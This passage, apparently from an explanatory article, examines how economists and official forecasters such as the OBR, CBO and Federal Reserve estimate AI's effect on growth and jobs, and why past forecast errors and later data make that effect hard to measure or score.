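The finding is much less secure for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress by 2030 may expect very different AI by 2050, and the method counts this as disagreement about economic effects. One respondent wrote that AI's state in 2030 has "very little bearing" on its state in 2050. The researchers acknowledge that respondents may also have pictured different abilities under the same label.

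The choice of scenario accounts for only about 5% of the variance in growth because the economists expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point. The share rises steeply as the expected effect grows. If they expected growth of 10% after rapid progress, still with a 14% chance, the variance between scenarios would be about 7, three times the total variance in the survey. Adding AI to a fan chart of growth may therefore change it very little or completely, depending on how much growth rapid progress would add, which economists disagree about.

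### AI in official forecasts

According to the OBR's July 2026 report on the next fifty years, the most optimistic estimates suggest that AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while more cautious estimates put the gain below 0.2 points. The OBR calls the size of the effect "highly uncertain". The 0.8 points is the top of this range, not the OBR's central forecast, although news stories have reported it as the OBR's estimate.

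The OBR includes a growing effect from AI in its baseline, but doesn't say how large it is. Total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently an economy uses its workers and equipment, grows by 0.8% a year at the end of the OBR's five-year forecast and by 1.0% a decade later. The OBR links this 0.2-percentage-point rise to AI and the fading effects of Brexit together.

For the long run, the OBR gives two alternative productivity scenarios based on British history. In the first, productivity grows as it did in the decades before the financial crisis, about 0.4 percentage points a year faster than in the baseline, which would make the economy almost 17% larger than the baseline by 2075–76. In the second, it grows as it has since 2009, about 1.2 points a year slower than in the baseline, and the economy would be 35% smaller by the same date. The faster scenario adds only half as much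 growth as the most optimistic estimates of AI's effect, so a forecaster who takes those estimates seriously would need to allow for faster growth than either scenario shows.

The OBR bases the width of its fan charts on past forecast errors, so the charts include no separate allowance for AI. AI could still affect the central forecast, though probably not by much within five years. A news summary on the website AllMind, *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour*, reports that the OBR expects most of the gains to come after its current forecast period.

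Karger and colleagues compare the surveyed economists' forecasts with long-run projections from the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO). The CBO expects total factor productivity to grow by about 0.8% a year in 2025–2029 and 1.1% in the late 2040s, while the economists expected 1.2% and 1.5%. Neither set of figures shows how much of the growth comes from AI.

The CBO also expects labour force participation of about 62% in the late 2040s. This is within the economists' overall 80% range for 2050, but above their range for rapid AI progress. If AI advances rapidly, most of them would therefore expect the CBO's projection to be too high.

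### Why past errors can't set the width

A band based on past forecast errors allows only for surprises like those in its record. Records that reach back to the late 1990s include a useful precedent for AI, the computer boom, which arguably added 0.65 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity growth. That is close to the optimistic estimates for AI. But the Federal Reserve uses only the past twenty years of errors, which no longer cover that boom.

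Even so, an extra 0.8 points a year would barely show on a fan chart of yearly growth. The Federal Reserve's typical error in forecasting growth two calendar years ahead is 2.2 points. If its central forecast were 0.8 points too low and its errors otherwise followed a bell curve, the share of outcomes within 2.2 points of the forecast would fall only from 68% to 65%. But after ten years of this extra growth, the economy would be about 8% larger than forecast, so a fan chart for its size would be centred far too low even though the one for yearly growth still looked well calibrated.

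Past errors are no help in judging the chance of 10% annual growth, because no modern American forecaster has underestimated growth by that much on account of a technology. An official forecaster could keep the usual band for ordinary circumstances and add a rapid-growth scenario, as in the invented example. The forecaster would have to use judgement to set that scenario's probability and growth rate, and should publish both. The forecaster should also check how much growth from AI the central forecast already assumes, to avoid counting the same gains twice.

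### Revisions and slow effects

Growth forecasts have a clear outcome, but statisticians may revise it for years. Karger and colleagues will settle their growth questions with official figures from an online database, but they don't specify which edition counts. The OBR is more precise, specifying in its June 2026 evaluation that its economic outcomes come from the release of 12 February 2026.

Revisions to growth figures may matter especially for AI. One economist in the survey pointed out that gains from a new technology can go unmeasured at first, because companies invest in things that statistics capture poorly, such as reorganising their work. If statisticians later start counting this investment, as they did with software, they could raise the growth figures for the late 2020s long after researchers have scored the forecasts.

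The long wait for outcomes is a bigger problem. The question about growth in 2025–2029 will have only one outcome in 2030, and the next outcome will take another twenty years. Respondents also gave 80% ranges for unemployment and inflation in March 2026 and for growth in 2026. Those ranges can be checked sooner, but they provide evidence only about short-range forecasts.

The ranges for rapid progress will probably never be scored, because they apply only if that scenario happens, and the economists gave it a 14% chance. They are also among the widest in the survey and matter most to a government preparing for large job losses.

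### Separating AI from everything else

Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 2.5%, including 0.5 points from AI, and growth turns out to be exactly 2.5%. AI may have added 0.5 points as expected. Or it may have added 1.5 points while a trade war took away one, or added nothing while high immigration made up the difference. The forecast of total growth gets an excellent score in all three cases. Nobody can score the forecast of AI's contribution this way, because that requires knowing how the economy would have grown without AI.

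A long record would help only slowly. If AI adds 0.8 points a year, and forecasts that leave it out have a typical error of 2.2 points from other causes, the average error over $n$ independent years has a standard error of $2.2/\sqrt{n}$. The effect of AI is twice that standard error only after

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 2.2}{0.8}\right)^2 \approx 30 \text{ years.}$$

An effect of five percentage points a year would be noticeable almost immediately. But in either case the data would show only that growth had been higher than expected, which could have other causes.

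Official forecasters already face this problem with more familiar causes. The OBR says the 2022 rise in energy prices may have contributed to Britain's weak productivity growth, but its effect is hard to separate from many other influences. In November 2025, the OBR lowered its forecast of average growth by 0.3 percentage points because it expected weaker underlying productivity growth. If AI added 0.3 points to average growth over the same years, total growth might not change.

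More detailed data can help, but don't always settle the question. Karger and colleagues describe an American study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall, but no link to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI, so something else may have caused at least part of the fall.

Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would eliminate about 10 million American jobs by 2050. They compare the economists' median forecasts of labour force participation after slow progress (59.2%) and rapid progress (55.0%). In an adult population of about 270 million, that gap of 4.2 points means 11 million fewer people in the labour force, which they round down. They warn that the two scenarios may differ in ways other than AI progress. The slow scenario also includes fairly capable AI, so the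 gap doesn't measure AI's whole effect. And since only one scenario can happen, nobody will be able to observe the difference between them.

Forecasters can still ask questions about AI that let them score the answers. The survey asked what share of their working hours Americans would spend using generative AI at the start of 2030, according to a future edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The economists' median forecast was 10.1%, or 24.2% if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 3% in late 2024. This share measures use rather than benefit, since people can spend many hours using a tool that doesn't make them more productive.

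Forecasters could answer a similar question by predicting a named study's estimate of how much AI has added to productivity growth. That question would have a definite answer, as long as the researchers fix their method in advance. But forecasters would be scored on how well they predicted the estimate, which could be wrong about AI's actual effect.
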